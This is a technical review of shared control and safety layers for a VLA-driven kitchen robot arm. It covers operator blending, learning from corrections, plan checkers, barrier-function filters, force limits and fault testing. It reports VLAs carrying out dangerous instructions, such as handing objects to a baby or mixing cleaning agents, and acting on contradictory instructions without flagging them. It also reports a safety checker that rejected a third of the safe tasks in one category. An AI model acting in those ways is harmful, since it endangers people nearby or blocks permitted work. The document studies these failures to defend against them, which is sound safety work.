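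The gain in success also depends on how well people can steer without help. When experienced operators controlled the real arm from the same room, teleoperation succeeded every time on three tasks, compared with 98.3% for the agreement rule and 93.3% for equal blending. In ten difficult simulated tasks, teleoperation succeeded in 98.8% of an expert's runs and the combined methods in 93% to 97%. But the combined methods took 11 to 13 seconds instead of 46, and needed the expert's input in at most 30% of steps.

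A man with quadriplegia who had a lot of experience with robot arms also tested the system at home, using large joysticks. On the real arm, the combined methods were as successful as teleoperation and 15.5% faster. But he ranked teleoperation first and rated its workload at 27.5, compared with 36.7 to 44.2 for the others. He had received no training in the new methods and did not know which one was active, which may have made the arm harder to predict. His preference matches Gopinath and colleagues' finding that some people accept slower work to keep control.

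### Letting the joystick shape the movement

Averaging the operator's command with the robot's can give a result worse than either. Suppose the VLA could grip the bowl's rim on the left or the right. If it chooses the right and the operator pushes left, the average puts the fingers in the middle of the bowl. It would be better if the push made the VLA choose the left side and turn the wrist to suit it.

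*Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (Yousefi, Chen and Sharf, 2023) describes policy shaping as an alternative to policy blending. Blending combines the operator's command with the robot's after each has been produced separately. Shaping instead feeds the operator's command into the robot's policy, and only the policy's output reaches the arm. They note that shaping takes more computation and that users have found it less comfortable, even where it performed better.

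Song and colleagues' system, Assistron, shapes the movements of π0.5 in this way. It calls the user just before the gripper grasps or releases something, because the researchers found that VLAs often fail at these moments. A small network uses the wrist camera's image to estimate whether the gripper will open or close within about two seconds. The system calls the user only if the network predicts that this is likely and the VLA is also about to switch the gripper. It then suspends the VLA's gripper command and alerts the user on the screen and through the joystick. The user can also step in at any other time by moving the joystick.

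These calls happen at every grasp and release, whether or not the VLA would have succeeded alone. Heating a bowl would need at least four, because the arm must grip and release both the door handle and the bowl. That many calls is reasonable for someone using their own robot arm at the kitchen table, but not for an operator looking after ten kitchens. The calls also don't protect against accidents between grasping and releasing, such as the arm knocking over a glass.

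During an intervention, Assistron treats the joystick command as evidence about the movement the user wants. By Bayes' rule, a movement is probable if the VLA considers it plausible and it would also explain the joystick command. To find such movements, Assistron changes how π0.5 generates them. π0.5 starts with random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they form an action chunk. At each step, Assistron adds a push toward the joystick command. For a single number in the chunk, the push is approximately

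push = (1 − t)/t × (u − â)/(r² + σ²)

Here t runs from 0 at the start of the process to 1 at the end, u is the joystick command, and â is the value the VLA is currently moving toward. The term r² is the remaining uncertainty about the final movement and shrinks to zero by the end. The designer chooses σ², the uncertainty in the joystick command. A small σ² makes the arm follow the joystick closely, and a large one gives the VLA more influence.

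Halfway through the process, t and r² are both 0.5. Suppose the operator moves the joystick to −1 (left) while the VLA's current prediction is 0.2 (slightly right), a difference of −1.2. The push is −2 if σ² = 0.1 and −0.5 if σ² = 1.9. The VLA then continues from the adjusted numbers, so it can still change the other parts of the movement to match.

Song and colleagues compared this method with linear averaging and direct control on one task, putting a toy grape in a drawer. With this method, the gripper took a significantly shorter path than with either alternative, and participants finished significantly faster than with direct control. The researchers also tried an older technique that starts generating from a noisy version of the joystick command, but the arm moved erratically, with about four times the acceleration. π0.5 generates 32 numbers for each moment, but only eight of them move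 the robot. The joystick doesn't supply the other 24, and filling them with random values disrupted the whole movement.

In the table-rearranging study, the novices completed nearly as much of the work with Assistron as with the joystick alone. They took longer with Assistron, averaging 325 seconds compared with 306, partly because the VLA moves cautiously. While using Assistron, they operated the joystick for 41.7% of the time and spoke to the robot for another 14.8%. Assistron saved the most time for people who were slow with the joystick alone. Despite the longer average time, participants rated Assistron as quicker and easier to use, but they gave it a lower rating for doing what they wanted.

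Song and colleagues did not test the rule that worked so well for Zhou and colleagues, in which the person simply takes over and the VLA resumes afterward. So it is still unclear whether shaping the VLA's movements is worth the extra complexity.

Shaping also assumes that the VLA might have made the movement the operator wants. Song and colleagues warn that shaping can't reliably correct serious misunderstandings, such as when the VLA heads for an irrelevant part of the room. Chan and Kao (2026) report more encouraging results with a different VLA, π0-FAST, in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*. π0-FAST generates each action chunk as a series of tokens, where the first tokens describe the broad direction and later ones the details. When the user pressed a direction key, the system replaced the first few tokens with ones for that direction,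 and the VLA generated the rest.

With one token replaced, the arm picked up the block in the intended direction in 38% of trials, and with two it did so every time. Replacing six made the path less direct, because the VLA could do less to refine the movement. On two instructions for which π0-FAST picked up the wrong block every time, steering raised success to 100% by changing less than a quarter of the tokens. The VLA could already pick up the right block, which probably made the correction easy. In a test with seven users, steering raised success from 10.0% to 72.5% for putting a toy banana in a drawer and closing the drawer, and from 16.7% to 93.8% for swapping objects.

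For the kitchen arm, shaping looks useful when the VLA chooses the right bowl but grips it poorly. If the VLA keeps reaching for the metal bowl instead, the operator should be able to switch it off, for example with a button that holds α at 0 until the operator changes it.

### Giving control back

In SAPS, the VLA resumes as soon as the joystick is at rest. This makes short corrections easy, but the VLA also resumes when the operator has only paused to think. On the real arm, the VLA planned only about twice a second. For up to half a second after the operator lets go, the arm may therefore carry out a movement planned before the correction ended, unless the system discards the old action chunk.

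Assistron returns control to the robot once the operator has completed the grasp or release and stopped steering. This is a better sign that the correction is over, but it works only for corrections that end in a grasp or release. ThriftyDAgger instead waits until the robot's proposed actions are close to the operator's and the estimated risk is low. A button is clearer still, but the operator has to press it after every correction.

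The kitchen robot can use these rules together. If the operator nudges a gripper that was doing well, the VLA can resume when they release the stick, perhaps after half a second without input. If an alarm caused the takeover, the VLA should resume only when the operator presses a button. In both cases, it should make a new plan from a new image.

The change can also be gradual. If the system moves α halfway to its new value at every step, a switch from 1 to 0 passes through 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. At ten steps a second, the operator has nearly 90% of the control after 0.3 seconds, and the arm doesn't jerk. This smoothing suits small corrections, but an emergency stop must bypass it.

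### Learning from the operator's corrections

Each correction can serve as training data because it shows what the robot should have done. A policy trained only on good demonstrations hasn't learned to recover from its own mistakes, so one small error can lead to larger ones. DAgger, an older method, has an expert supply the right action for situations the policy gets into as it learns. But control switches randomly between the expert and the policy during training, and people steer badly when their commands take effect only some of the time, as they would if the controls lagged.

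In *HG-DAgger*, by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), the person decides when to intervene. The person takes over completely, brings the robot back to a safe situation and returns control. The method adds only the person's actions during the takeover to the training data, then retrains the policy. Kelly and colleagues tested this on driving, where a person took over by turning the steering wheel and returned control with a button. With the same number of expert actions, the policy learned faster and more steadily than with DAgger or with demonstrations alone. They warn that the method is unsuitable where a person can't recognize and react to danger quickly.

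In *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the arm executes a blend of the operator's and the policy's commands during a correction, and the policy trains on the blended movement. The policy's share depends on how well the two commands agree, how familiar the scene is to the policy, and how hard the operator pushes. The system calculates this share separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, so when an operator shifts the gripper sideways, the policy still controls the wrist.

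The robot's share of control falls sharply as the person pushes the stick harder. If the scene is familiar and both commands point the same way, the formula gives the robot a share of 91% when the stick is pushed a fifth of the way, 25% at half and practically zero at full. Pushing harder is a more natural way to regain control than pulling backward against the robot, as operators do in SAPS.

Two of the researchers supplied the corrections in five rounds, and the robot then worked alone. The table shows its success rates:

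| Task | HG-DAgger | BlenDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in a cupboard (real arm) | 40% | 70% |
| Scoop almonds into a bag (real arm) | 15% | 50% |
| Prepare coffee (simulated) | 19% | 27% |
| Thaw food in a microwave (simulated) | 5% | 12% |
| Move an object to a cabinet (simulated) | about 90% | about 90% |

The real-arm figures come from 20 runs each, so 70% and 40% mean 14 and 8 successes. The microwave task shows that corrections alone fall far short of teaching a long task to a policy that starts with no successes. The policies were also small and trained for one task each, and a large VLA may respond differently.

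Smith and colleagues found that blended corrections began and ended 57% more smoothly and stayed closer to movements the policy had already learned. A person steering alone tends to move the arm in one direction at a time, which is hard for a policy to imitate. The exact weighting seems to matter less for learning. On the coffee task, after three rounds, the success rate was 15% with a fixed α of 0.5, 27% with the full formula, and 5% with HG-DAgger. But the arm took 1.15 seconds to start moving roughly as the person commanded with the fixed weight, and only 0.20 seconds with the full formula.

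Fourteen novices also gave corrections on the two real tasks. With blending, they finished faster and intervened for fewer steps, but did not report a lower workload. Their corrections were less useful for training than the researchers'. BlenDAgger still improved the policy in every test, whereas HG-DAgger with novices' corrections reduced success at scooping almonds to zero.

Training on blended movements is risky because the policy partly learns from its own commands, which made up half of the blend on average during the researchers' corrections. That may be harmless when the policy is nearly right, but if the operator is steering away from the metal bowl, the blend may still contain part of the movement toward it. Smith and colleagues also tried executing the blend but training only on the person's commands. The policy learned more slowly at first but reached 23% on the coffee task by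 the third round, close to the 27% for blended training. For the kitchen arm, it therefore seems sensible to record both commands and train on the operator's own whenever the VLA was heading for the wrong object.

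## Checking every plan and command against safety limits

Corrections improve a policy on average, but they don't guarantee that it will avoid a particular mistake. The safety layer therefore needs limits that apply to every command, whether it comes from the planner, the VLA, the operator or a blend of them. It can reject a planned step, such as putting the metal bowl in the microwave, and change a motion command that would push the arm into the glass.

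### What VLAs do with dangerous and impossible instructions

VLAs can carry out dangerous instructions, even though most are built from vision-language models that encode a good deal of knowledge about household dangers. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of tasks, one safe and one dangerous, that need nearly the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. They trained four VLAs on the safe tasks alone. As the models got better at these, they also got better at the dangerous ones. By the end, π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks in simulation and 33% of the dangerous ones.

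The same happened on a real arm. The researchers used harmless stand-ins, such as a soft mannequin for the baby, and ran 100 trials per instruction:

| Type of task | Safe version completed | Dangerous version completed | Dangerous version, after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 0% |
| Inserting something into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 0% |
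| Mixing cleaning agents | 29% | 17% | 1% |
| Throwing away valuables | 42% | 41% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 0.4% |

A model can have a low completion rate on dangerous tasks because it is clumsy rather than careful. In the simulated outlet task, a VLA called NORA completed the dangerous version in 34% of runs, compared with 36% for another model. But NORA reached the point just before the accident in 62% of runs, compared with 46% for the other model. NORA failed more often at the last step, so a small improvement in its grip would make it more dangerous.

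For the refusal training, Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the arm starts its approach, then returns to a safe position. This hardly affected the safe tasks, which π0 still completed in 47.4% of real trials. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved pairs that look alike, as a plastic bowl and a metal bowl easily could. The arm also turns back before the critical point in every demonstration. As in the SAFI experiments, such training may fail if the VLA gets control later, when the metal bowl is already at the microwave door.

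VLAs also tend to act on instructions that make no sense. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) changed ordinary simulated tasks so that the instruction contradicted itself, named a missing object, described the scene wrongly or asked for something physically impossible. Eight VLAs still completed the original task in 22.5% to 77.2% of runs. π0.5 had the highest rate, compared with 94.5% on the same tasks when the instruction was valid. Self-contradictory instructions lowered its success rate only from 95.0% to 93.8%.

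Doing the original task isn't always harmful, since someone who asks for the red bowl when there is only a white one may be happy with the white one. But if the planner sends the step "pick up the ceramic bowl" and the counter holds only plastic and metal bowls, the VLA may pick up either without reporting the mismatch. Even when the models failed, they often moved the arm toward the original object first. Adding a request to check the instruction didn't reliably help. It reduced π0-FAST's completion of invalid tasks by 20.8 percentage points, but also reduced its success on valid ones by 38.8 points. A program should therefore confirm that the object is present before sending the step to the VLA.

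A robot can also break safety limits while successfully completing an ordinary, sensible task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replayed simulated runs and checked them for excessive contact force, tilted or slipping objects, overloaded joints, and bystander objects that moved more than 5 millimeters. Fifteen VLAs succeeded in over 90% of their tabletop tasks, yet 18% to 28% of their runs broke at least one limit. In simulated kitchens, 38% to 56% of the successful runs did.

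In the kitchen runs, models that succeeded more often did not stay within the safety limits much more often. Among five models tested under identical conditions, success ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of runs within all the limits stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. The exact percentages depend on where the researchers set the limits, and a small violation, such as moving a glass 6 millimeters, is seldom serious. However, the ranking of models changed little when the researchers adjusted the limits moderately.

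Weak models complete fewer forbidden tasks but cause more accidents, such as knocking over glasses. Fan and colleagues found that 58% of failed runs broke a safety limit, compared with 22% of successful ones. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) likewise reports that weaker models fail more dangerously.

Training can reduce this kind of damage too. Fan and colleagues took pairs of successful runs from the same starting position, one safe and one unsafe, and trained π0.5 to prefer the safe one. On one group of tabletop tasks, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. About one run in eleven still broke a limit, so the trained model still needs a safety check during execution.

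### Checking the plan before the arm moves

The simplest plan check for the kitchen is a fixed rule. Before the planner's step goes to the VLA, a program looks up the object and the destination. If the step would put a metal object in the microwave, the program rejects it. If the material is unknown, the program prompts the operator. Fixed rules are fast and easy to test, but someone has to think of each one in advance, and nobody can list every dangerous combination of objects in a home.

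A second language model can look for dangers that nobody listed. *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) describes SAFER, a system in which one model writes the plan and another checks it for hazards, such as two robots in the same space or a missing step. The first model then revises the plan. Separating the jobs keeps the safety instructions from competing with the task history for room in one prompt.

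Khan and colleagues tested SAFER on 40 simulated tasks for teams of robots. A third language model counted violations of 15 safety criteria. With GPT-4o as planner, the average fell from about 35 violations per task without SAFER to 18 with it, a 47% drop. The plans also became shorter, which leaves fewer steps where violations can occur, but violations per step still fell from about 2.0 to 1.2. SAFER with DeepSeek-R1 had 77.5% fewer violations than GPT-4o without SAFER, but that comparison changes both the model and the method, so it doesn't show how much SAFER contributed.

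The language model judge counted eighteen violations per task, which is strange for plans that had just passed a safety review. Either the plans were still hazardous or the judge counted trivial things. People would have to label some of the plans to find out which, because the judge's count alone isn't enough to tell.

A reviewer that reads the same conversation as the planner may also accept the same bad argument. If the operator types "the metal bowl is fine, I've done it before", both models may go along with it. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, avoid this in a system called RoboGuard. Its safety model never sees the user's instruction. It receives general rules from the designer, a description of what the robot can do, and a map of the places and objects around it. From these it writes specific rules in temporal logic, a formal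 language for what may happen and in what order. In the kitchen, two such rules might be:

G ¬place(metal_bowl, microwave)

¬start(microwave) U close(door)

G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The first line forbids putting the metal bowl in the microwave, and the second forbids starting the microwave before closing the door. An ordinary program turns the rules into a state machine and runs the planned steps through it one by one. If the plan breaks a rule, RoboGuard replaces it with a plan that satisfies all of them. RoboGuard prevented most unsafe plans when the researchers tried to make a wheeled robot act unsafely.

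Ravichandran and colleagues proved that RoboGuard's output always satisfies the written rules. The proof doesn't cover whether the safety model writes the right rules. If the model fails to identify the shiny bowl as metal, it writes no rule about the bowl, and the state machine approves a dangerous plan because the plan breaks none of the written rules.

*HazardArena* gives some idea of how often a model misses a danger. Chen and colleagues had an open vision-language model with 32 billion parameters use the instruction and the camera image to judge whether each task was safe. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but only 73% of chemical hazards and none of the threats to property, perhaps because throwing away a wallet looks like tidying up. It also rejected a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. With the image alone, it caught only 24% of hazards, so a model used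 for this check needs the instruction too. A newer and larger model would probably do better, but a designer should still measure its misses separately for each type of hazard, because a good average can hide a category in which it catches nothing.

### Slowing down as the gap closes

An approved step can still end in a collision, because "pick up the plastic bowl" doesn't specify how the arm should move. A faster arm needs more distance to stop. A simple motion filter that stops the arm at a fixed distance from the glass would therefore need a distance large enough for full speed, which would keep even a slow arm from working near the glass.

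A control barrier function solves this by making the permitted speed of approach depend on the remaining gap. It starts with a quantity h that is positive while the arm is safe and reaches zero at the limit. For collisions, a natural choice is

h = distance to the obstacle − safety margin

The rule then limits how much h may shrink in one step:

h at the next step ≥ (1 − γ) × h now

Here γ is a fraction the designer chooses. Suppose the gripper is 10 centimeters from the glass and the margin is 2 centimeters, so h is 8 centimeters. If h may shrink by a fifth per step, the arm may approach by 1.6 centimeters now. That leaves h at 6.4 centimeters, so the next step may be at most 1.28 centimeters:

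| Step | Distance to the glass | h | Largest permitted approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | 8 cm | 1.6 cm |
| 2 | 8.4 cm | 6.4 cm | 1.28 cm |
| 3 | 7.12 cm | 5.12 cm | 1.02 cm |
| 10 | 3.07 cm | 1.07 cm | 0.21 cm |

The arm keeps getting closer to the margin but never crosses it. If the VLA commands a slower 1 centimeter per step, the filter leaves the first four steps unchanged. By the fifth, h has fallen to 4 centimeters, so the filter shortens the step to 0.8 centimeters.

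When a command breaks the rule, the filter looks for the nearest command that doesn't:

minimize |safe command − requested command|², subject to: change in h ≥ −γ × h

Suppose the operator asks the gripper to move 3 centimeters toward a cupboard door and 2 centimeters along it, and h is again 8 centimeters. The filter reduces the movement toward the door to 1.6 centimeters and leaves the movement along it unchanged. The arm slides along the door instead of stopping, and the operator gets most of the movement they asked for.

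The rule also works if the arm is already too close. If someone puts a jar down beside the gripper and h becomes −1 centimeter, the next value must be at least −0.8, so the arm has to back away by 0.2 centimeters or more. If the glass slides toward the gripper by half a centimeter per step, that movement counts against the allowance, and the arm in the first row of the table may approach by only 1.1 centimeters. The filter can account for this only if it is given the speed and direction of the glass.

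### Why the filter comes after blending

Suppose a post stands between the gripper and the bowl. The operator steers 10 centimeters to the left of it, and the VLA steers 10 centimeters to the right. Both paths are clear. If the system averages the two commands, the sideways motions cancel and the gripper goes straight into the post.

A filter that checked the operator's and the VLA's commands separately would allow both. The filter has to check the blended command, because the arm will execute that one. It then stops the gripper short of the post, but it doesn't determine which way the arm should go around. If the two commands keep canceling, the arm stays there until the operator switches off the VLA or pushes harder to one side.

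Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) built such a filter, called BarrierIK, in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*. It works during inverse kinematics, the calculation of which joint angles will put the hand in the desired position. The system first blends the operator's target with the robot's. BarrierIK then searches for joint angles that bring the hand close to the blended target while obeying the barrier rule. Because it measures the distance from every link of the arm to every obstacle, it can keep the elbow, as well as the gripper, off the cupboard.

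The researchers compared BarrierIK with two alternatives. One ignored obstacles. The other added a penalty for being near them, which the program could accept if following the target seemed more important. They ran 40 simulated trials of each of two tasks without an operator. In one task, the hand passed through openings in a shelf-like frame on a path that deliberately cut into the edges. In the other, it turned in place while three cylinders moved slowly around it. These are the average numbers of collisions per trial:

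| Method | Shelf | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle avoidance | 44.1 | 13.4 |
| Penalty for being close | 19.3 | 1.6 |
| BarrierIK | 16.8 | 2.1 |

BarrierIK did not prevent all collisions, and around moving obstacles it had slightly more than the penalty method did. Guler and colleagues report that its contacts were shorter and shallower in both tasks. They attribute the remaining violations to the arm moving in discrete steps and to a solver that satisfies the rule only approximately. BarrierIK also had no estimate of how fast the obstacles were moving. Its joint movements were jerkier than with the penalty method, which could matter when the arm is carrying a full glass.

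Ten people then used virtual reality to control a simulated arm, picking up three cubes among obstacles and putting them in a basket. They tried all three methods with and without assistance from the robot, five times each. A trial failed if it took longer than three minutes or involved more than five collisions. Most combinations succeeded about 80% of the time.

Assistance tended to increase collisions when the system ignored obstacles or only penalized closeness to them. Assisted control had fewer collisions with BarrierIK than with either alternative, but BarrierIK without assistance had the fewest. Because so few people took part, the researchers don't claim that these differences are statistically significant. The filter seems to remove some of the danger that blending adds, but there is no evidence in the study that blending makes a filtered arm safer. After an alarm, the kitchen operator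 should therefore have unassisted control with the filter still on.

Some participants liked BarrierIK with assistance best, and others preferred to steer without assistance or obstacle avoidance. Assisted BarrierIK had the best average score in a questionnaire on workload, control and safety, followed by steering with neither, but the differences were not significant. Even people who dislike a safety filter may need one when someone else is in the kitchen.

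### Turning common sense into forbidden space

A collision filter lets the arm carry a full glass of water over a laptop, because the air above a laptop is empty. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, extended the barrier rule to dangers of this kind. Their system builds a three-dimensional map of the scene and labels the objects. GPT-4o then answers questions about the object in the gripper and each object nearby:

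- Is any position dangerous, such as above, below or around the other object?
- Should the arm approach that object with extra caution?
- May the gripper tilt what it is holding?

If the arm holds a cup of water and a laptop is on the table, the model labels the space above the laptop as dangerous. The program then extends the laptop's shape upward to the top of the robot's reach and treats the whole column as an obstacle. For extra caution, it also reduces how fast h may shrink. In the worked example, lowering the limit from a fifth to a tenth per step would cut the permitted approach from 1.6 centimeters to 0.8. If the arm holds a dry sponge instead, the program doesn't block the space above the laptop.

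The researchers compared the semantic filter with a purely geometric one on a real arm, over 40 teleoperated movements each. When the arm carried a cup of water near a laptop and books, the geometric filter allowed violations for 42% of the time. The semantic filter allowed none in any scene. In a kitchen, it also stopped trained policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a spray can on a stove. The filter doesn't have to slow people down, since in a test of carrying bottles by teleoperation, they completed 132 movements an hour with it and 120 without.

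The count of zero violations shows that the filter enforces its rules well, but not that they are the right rules, because the language model wrote them. Brunke and colleagues checked the rules separately on a set of more than 50 constraints. With a separate prompt for each question, GPT-4o found 99% of the constraints that people considered correct, but only 60% of those it proposed were correct. Asking for everything at once reduced these figures to 78% and 29%. The researchers also adjusted the prompt until it did well on this set, so results might be worse in a new kitchen.

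It makes sense for a safety filter to include many needless rules if it then misses few necessary ones, but two wrong rules in every five is a lot. If the filter forbids the space above the bread, the cutting board and the newspaper, the arm may have no way to reach the sink, and operators would then want to turn the filter off. It would be better to show them each new rule in words, such as "no water above the laptop", and let them remove the needless ones. They should not be able to remove rules that the kitchen's owner has fixed.

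The scenes in that experiment didn't change unless the robot moved something. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model keeps revising the safety rules as a mobile robot moves. The system, CORE, might detect a wet-floor sign and mark the area around it as dangerous, or treat a row of traffic cones as a barrier even though the robot could fit between them. A barrier function then keeps the robot out of these areas.

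In 60 simulated trials, half of them designed to lead the robot into danger, CORE behaved correctly 95.0% of the time. The rate was 55.0% with rules that a language model wrote before the robot saw its surroundings, and 50.0% with obstacle avoidance alone. On a real four-legged robot, CORE behaved correctly in 86.6% of 30 trials. Most of the extra failures came from placing a rule in the wrong part of the room or failing to recognize an object.

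The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) contrasts fast geometric filters, such as control barrier functions, with slower systems that reason about rules, such as RoboGuard. CORE combines the two approaches, but its model took 4.1 seconds per image, and in some failures it recognized a dangerous area only after the robot had entered it. An arm moving at 25 centimeters per second travels about a meter in 4.1 seconds, so the kitchen arm should get its rules before it starts to move and pause when a new object appears.

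Ravichandran and colleagues also calculated a guarantee that 90% of CORE's journeys would be safe. They used 100 images to estimate how reliably the model detects dangers, and it correctly identified 85% of the unsafe areas in them. Like the threshold in KnowNo, the guarantee holds only if new places resemble the ones used to calculate it. It also allows one journey in ten to be unsafe, and that failure rate would be far too high for an arm that handles boiling water.

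### Adding a filter to a VLA

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts a barrier filter between the VLA, π0.5, and the motors, without retraining the VLA. Before the task, a vision-language model identifies the one object most likely to be in the way. Another program locates it in the image, and depth cameras supply its shape. The filter encloses the obstacle in one ellipsoid and the robot's hand in another, and keeps the two apart. The filter takes about a third of a millisecond per step.

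The researchers placed extra obstacles in 16 simulated tasks, either near the target or directly in the robot's path, and ran 1,600 episodes:

| Movements allowed | Method | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | π0.5 | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| Position only | π0.5 with filter | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| Position and rotation | π0.5 | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| Position and rotation | π0.5 with filter | 68.9% | 67.5% |

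The filter improved task success as well as safety, because an obstacle that the arm knocks over may roll in front of the target or block the way. Even with the filter, nearly a third of the runs with full movement had a collision. Sometimes the model named the wrong object, or the system misjudged its place or shape. The filter also protected only the hand, so another part of the arm could still hit something.

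On long tasks with full movement, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter sometimes pushed the hand into positions that were rare in π0.5's training data, such as higher above the table than usual. The VLA then behaved erratically and didn't recover. A filter can thus prevent a likely collision but cause erratic behavior instead. If the filter has to change many commands in a row, the monitor should stop the arm and call the operator.

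### Limits on speed, distance and force

People need stricter protection than glasses do, and that protection can't depend on a vision-language model recognizing a person in time. The international specification ISO/TS 15066 describes the two main approaches that industrial robots use when they share a space with people. The robot either keeps enough distance to stop before contact, or moves gently enough that contact doesn't injure anyone.

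The required distance has to cover everything that happens before the arm stands still:

minimum distance = distance the person can walk + distance the arm can travel + allowance for measurement errors and reach

In the earlier stopping example, the arm took 0.3 seconds and 5 centimeters to stop. A person walking toward it at 1.6 meters per second, a common assumption in safety standards, covers 48 centimeters in that time. These two distances plus an allowance of 20 centimeters total 73 centimeters, so the arm must begin stopping when the person is that far away.

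The person's movement accounts for most of that distance, so slowing the arm further gains little. Faster detection helps much more, since the person alone can cover 16 centimeters in every extra tenth of a second. If the system waited 4.1 seconds for CORE's model, someone could walk more than 6 meters. Distance monitoring therefore needs a fast, dependable sensor. Even then, a person cooking beside the arm would stay within 73 centimeters most of the time, and the arm would hardly ever move.

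An arm in a small kitchen will usually have to limit force instead. In a simple model of an impact, the force grows in proportion to speed:

peak force = speed × √(effective mass × stiffness)

The effective mass depends on both the arm and the part of the body it hits. The stiffness measures how much the skin and any padding resist compression. Suppose the effective mass is 1 kilogram and the stiffness is 40,000 newtons per meter. The force then peaks at 200 newtons in an impact at 1 meter per second, and at 50 newtons at 0.25 meters per second. Soft padding lowers the stiffness, so the arm can move faster without raising the peak force.

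Slow movement doesn't protect someone the arm has trapped, as in the fatal accident of 1984, so the controller also has to limit how hard the arm pushes. ISO/TS 15066 sets different limits for different parts of the body and allows up to twice as much force in a brief impact as in clamping. Pressure matters too, because a knife can injure someone at a force that would be harmless from a padded gripper. No general force limit therefore makes it safe for the arm to swing a knife near a person.

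*SafeVLA-Bench* suggests that there is little time to react to an impact. In unsafe simulated runs, the force typically stayed above the limit for only one control step in tabletop runs and four in kitchen runs, which is at most 200 milliseconds. The simulator calculates contact forces only roughly, but an operator couldn't intervene in time in either case. The force also exceeds the limit almost as soon as it starts to rise, so the arm has to slow down before contact.

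Fan and colleagues used a limit of 200 newtons as a rough stand-in for the industrial values. They used it to compare models in scenes without people, and nobody should treat it as a safe force for a person's hand or face. The kitchen arm's speed and force limits should be enforced by a controller that neither the language model nor the remote operator can change.

### What a filter doesn't know

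A barrier function needs a distance, and the system can't measure the distance to something it hasn't detected. Depth cameras often miss clear glass. A cup behind the bowl may be missing from the map, and a child's hand may enter from outside the camera's view. The filter could treat all unseen space as occupied, but then the arm could never reach behind anything. A better compromise is to look from another angle if possible, then move slowly and with a low force limit through any space that is still unseen.

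The filter also can't distinguish wanted contact from an accident. The gripper has to touch the bowl to pick it up, so the collision rule must exempt the bowl. Usually the planner sets this exemption by naming the target. If the planner names the metal bowl, the filter lets the gripper close on it. Pressing a button or shutting a door also takes some force. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, even the model with the fewest violations broke a limit in 57.1% of its successful attempts to turn on a microwave. Every model broke a limit in every successful attempt to move an object from a drawer to the counter. Some of these limits may be wrong for the task, but if designers relax them for the microwave button, the arm may also press that hard on a finger in front of it.

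A correct filter can also enforce the wrong rule. Suppose the map labels the shiny metal bowl "ceramic". The plan check finds no metal, the semantic filter doesn't block the microwave, and the barrier function guides the bowl past the door frame. The bowl then sparks in the microwave even though every program worked as designed. Designers can reduce this risk by having the checks use different evidence. For example, a metal detector in the gripper doesn't depend on the camera's label.

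## Testing a system and approving it for use

Checks that work separately can still fail together, so someone has to test the finished arm and decide whether to approve it for use. Before testing, that person should write down which results would make them reject the arm, because it is tempting to excuse a failure afterward.

They also need enough independence to say no. Figure's former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, is suing the company, claiming that it dismissed him for warning that its humanoids could fracture a skull. Figure denies this and says that he performed poorly, according to Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*

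### A test in six steps

1. List the hazards. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the maker defines what the machine is for, including foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards and estimates how severe and how likely each injury is. It then has to remove a hazard if it can, protect people if it can't, and warn users about what remains. Stocking the kitchen only with microwave-safe bowls removes a hazard, a metal detector in the gripper protects against it, and a warning label leaves it in place.
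2. Test each part alone. The planner gets labeled instructions, the monitor gets recorded runs, and the safety filter gets commands that would push the arm into a glass. Testers also measure the stopping distance at full speed with the heaviest load. In a test of the whole system, one part may hide another's failure.
3. Test the whole system with real operators. These should be the people who will do the job, using the real network and looking after as many robots as they will have at work. Developers know the arm too well to stand in for them.
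4. Inject faults, such as a frozen camera, to see whether the arm and the operator respond as planned.
5. Start under restrictions, and remove them one at a time.
6. Repeat the affected tests and recalculate the thresholds after every change of model, task or site.

### Injecting faults

The kitchen arm should pass at least these four tests:

| Fault | How to create it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
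| Late operator | The operator ignores a call for two minutes | The arm keeps its load secure and calls a second person, and the VLA stays off |
| Wrong answer | The operator chooses the metal bowl | The owner's rule blocks the microwave step |
| Frozen camera | A program repeats one image while the arm moves | The arm stops, refuses steering commands and shows the operator the image's age |
| Lost connection | A tester unplugs the network, then reconnects it | The arm holds or lowers its load and discards delayed commands |

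A policy that behaves safely at the start of a task may fail halfway through, as in the SAFI experiments, so testers should inject each fault before the grasp, during the lift, on the way to the microwave and at the release. They should also combine faults, for example by freezing the camera just after the operator takes over. An unbreakable cup and a padded dummy can stand in for the glass and the person.

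Testing four faults at four stages, ten times each, takes 160 trials. Ten repeats are enough to find a design error that shows up most of the time, but they can't show that a failure is rare. Even if all ten succeed, the failure rate for that combination of fault and stage could still be as high as 26%.

### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | How it can mislead when used alone |
|---|---|
| Task success | The bowl reaches the microwave, but the arm knocks over a glass on the way |
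| Harmful events | An arm that hardly moves causes none, and a short test may miss rare ones |
| Missed calls | A robot that calls at every step never misses one |
| Needless calls | A robot that never calls has none |
| Time under human control | It falls when the operator ignores problems |
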